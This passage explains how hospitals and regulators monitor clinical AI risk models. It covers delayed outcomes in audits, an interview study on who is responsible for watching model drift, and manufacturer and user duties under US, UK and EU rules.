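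Outcomes also arrive late. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests using an earlier outcome as a warning. If a model predicts 30-day survival, for instance, an auditor could check how well it ranks patients by 5-day survival. This would miss a fault that affects only later deaths. Still, the auditor of a risk score has an advantage over someone overseeing a chatbot, because the record will eventually show what happened to most patients, including those whose cases prompted no complaints.

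### Whose job it is

All this takes time, and many hospitals have not assigned anyone to do it. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025), in *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, interviewed 21 people who work on medical AI, mostly in the United States. Ten were specialists in clinical information systems, and the others were computer scientists, clinicians, and experts in law and ethics. Nearly all of them knew that models get worse over time. Most could describe a failure, usually one discovered by chance. One recalled a laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed that the data made no sense.

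When Owens and colleagues asked who should do the monitoring, interviewees tended to name someone other than themselves. A machine-learning researcher said that monitoring was not a researcher's role and that hospital IT departments were too busy with old software. Others doubted that doctors could do it while caring for patients. A legal expert compared relying on the doctor as the last check to sending every football player except the goalkeeper off the pitch. People who had learned to look after a model often left for better-paid jobs.

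Owens and colleagues believe this neglect is partly strategic, because hospitals are not always liable for harm they didn't know about. Their interviews better support a simpler explanation. Interviewees repeatedly mentioned the fear of being "left behind" by other institutions, which is a reason to install models quickly and check them later. The sample was small and drawn partly from personal contacts, so it can't show how common either motive is.

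One interviewee suggested copying the American rules for hospital laboratories. Each laboratory must have a named director responsible for checking tests locally, even those that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved. The kidney score would then have one person in charge of the audit, with the authority to switch the flags off.

The law puts most of the duty on manufacturers. In the United States, medical device manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians, but only if the clinicians can review the basis for its advice themselves. An event model that gives a risk without reasons seems unlikely to qualify. Owens and colleagues nevertheless describe the FDA's authority over AI in hospitals as limited. In June 2025, Great Britain introduced stricter rules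 on how manufacturers must monitor devices already in use. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation also requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on devices in use.

A manufacturer may never learn that one hospital's creatinine results are arriving late. The EU's AI Act addresses this by requiring both the organisations that use a high-risk system and the companies that supply it to monitor it. But an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).
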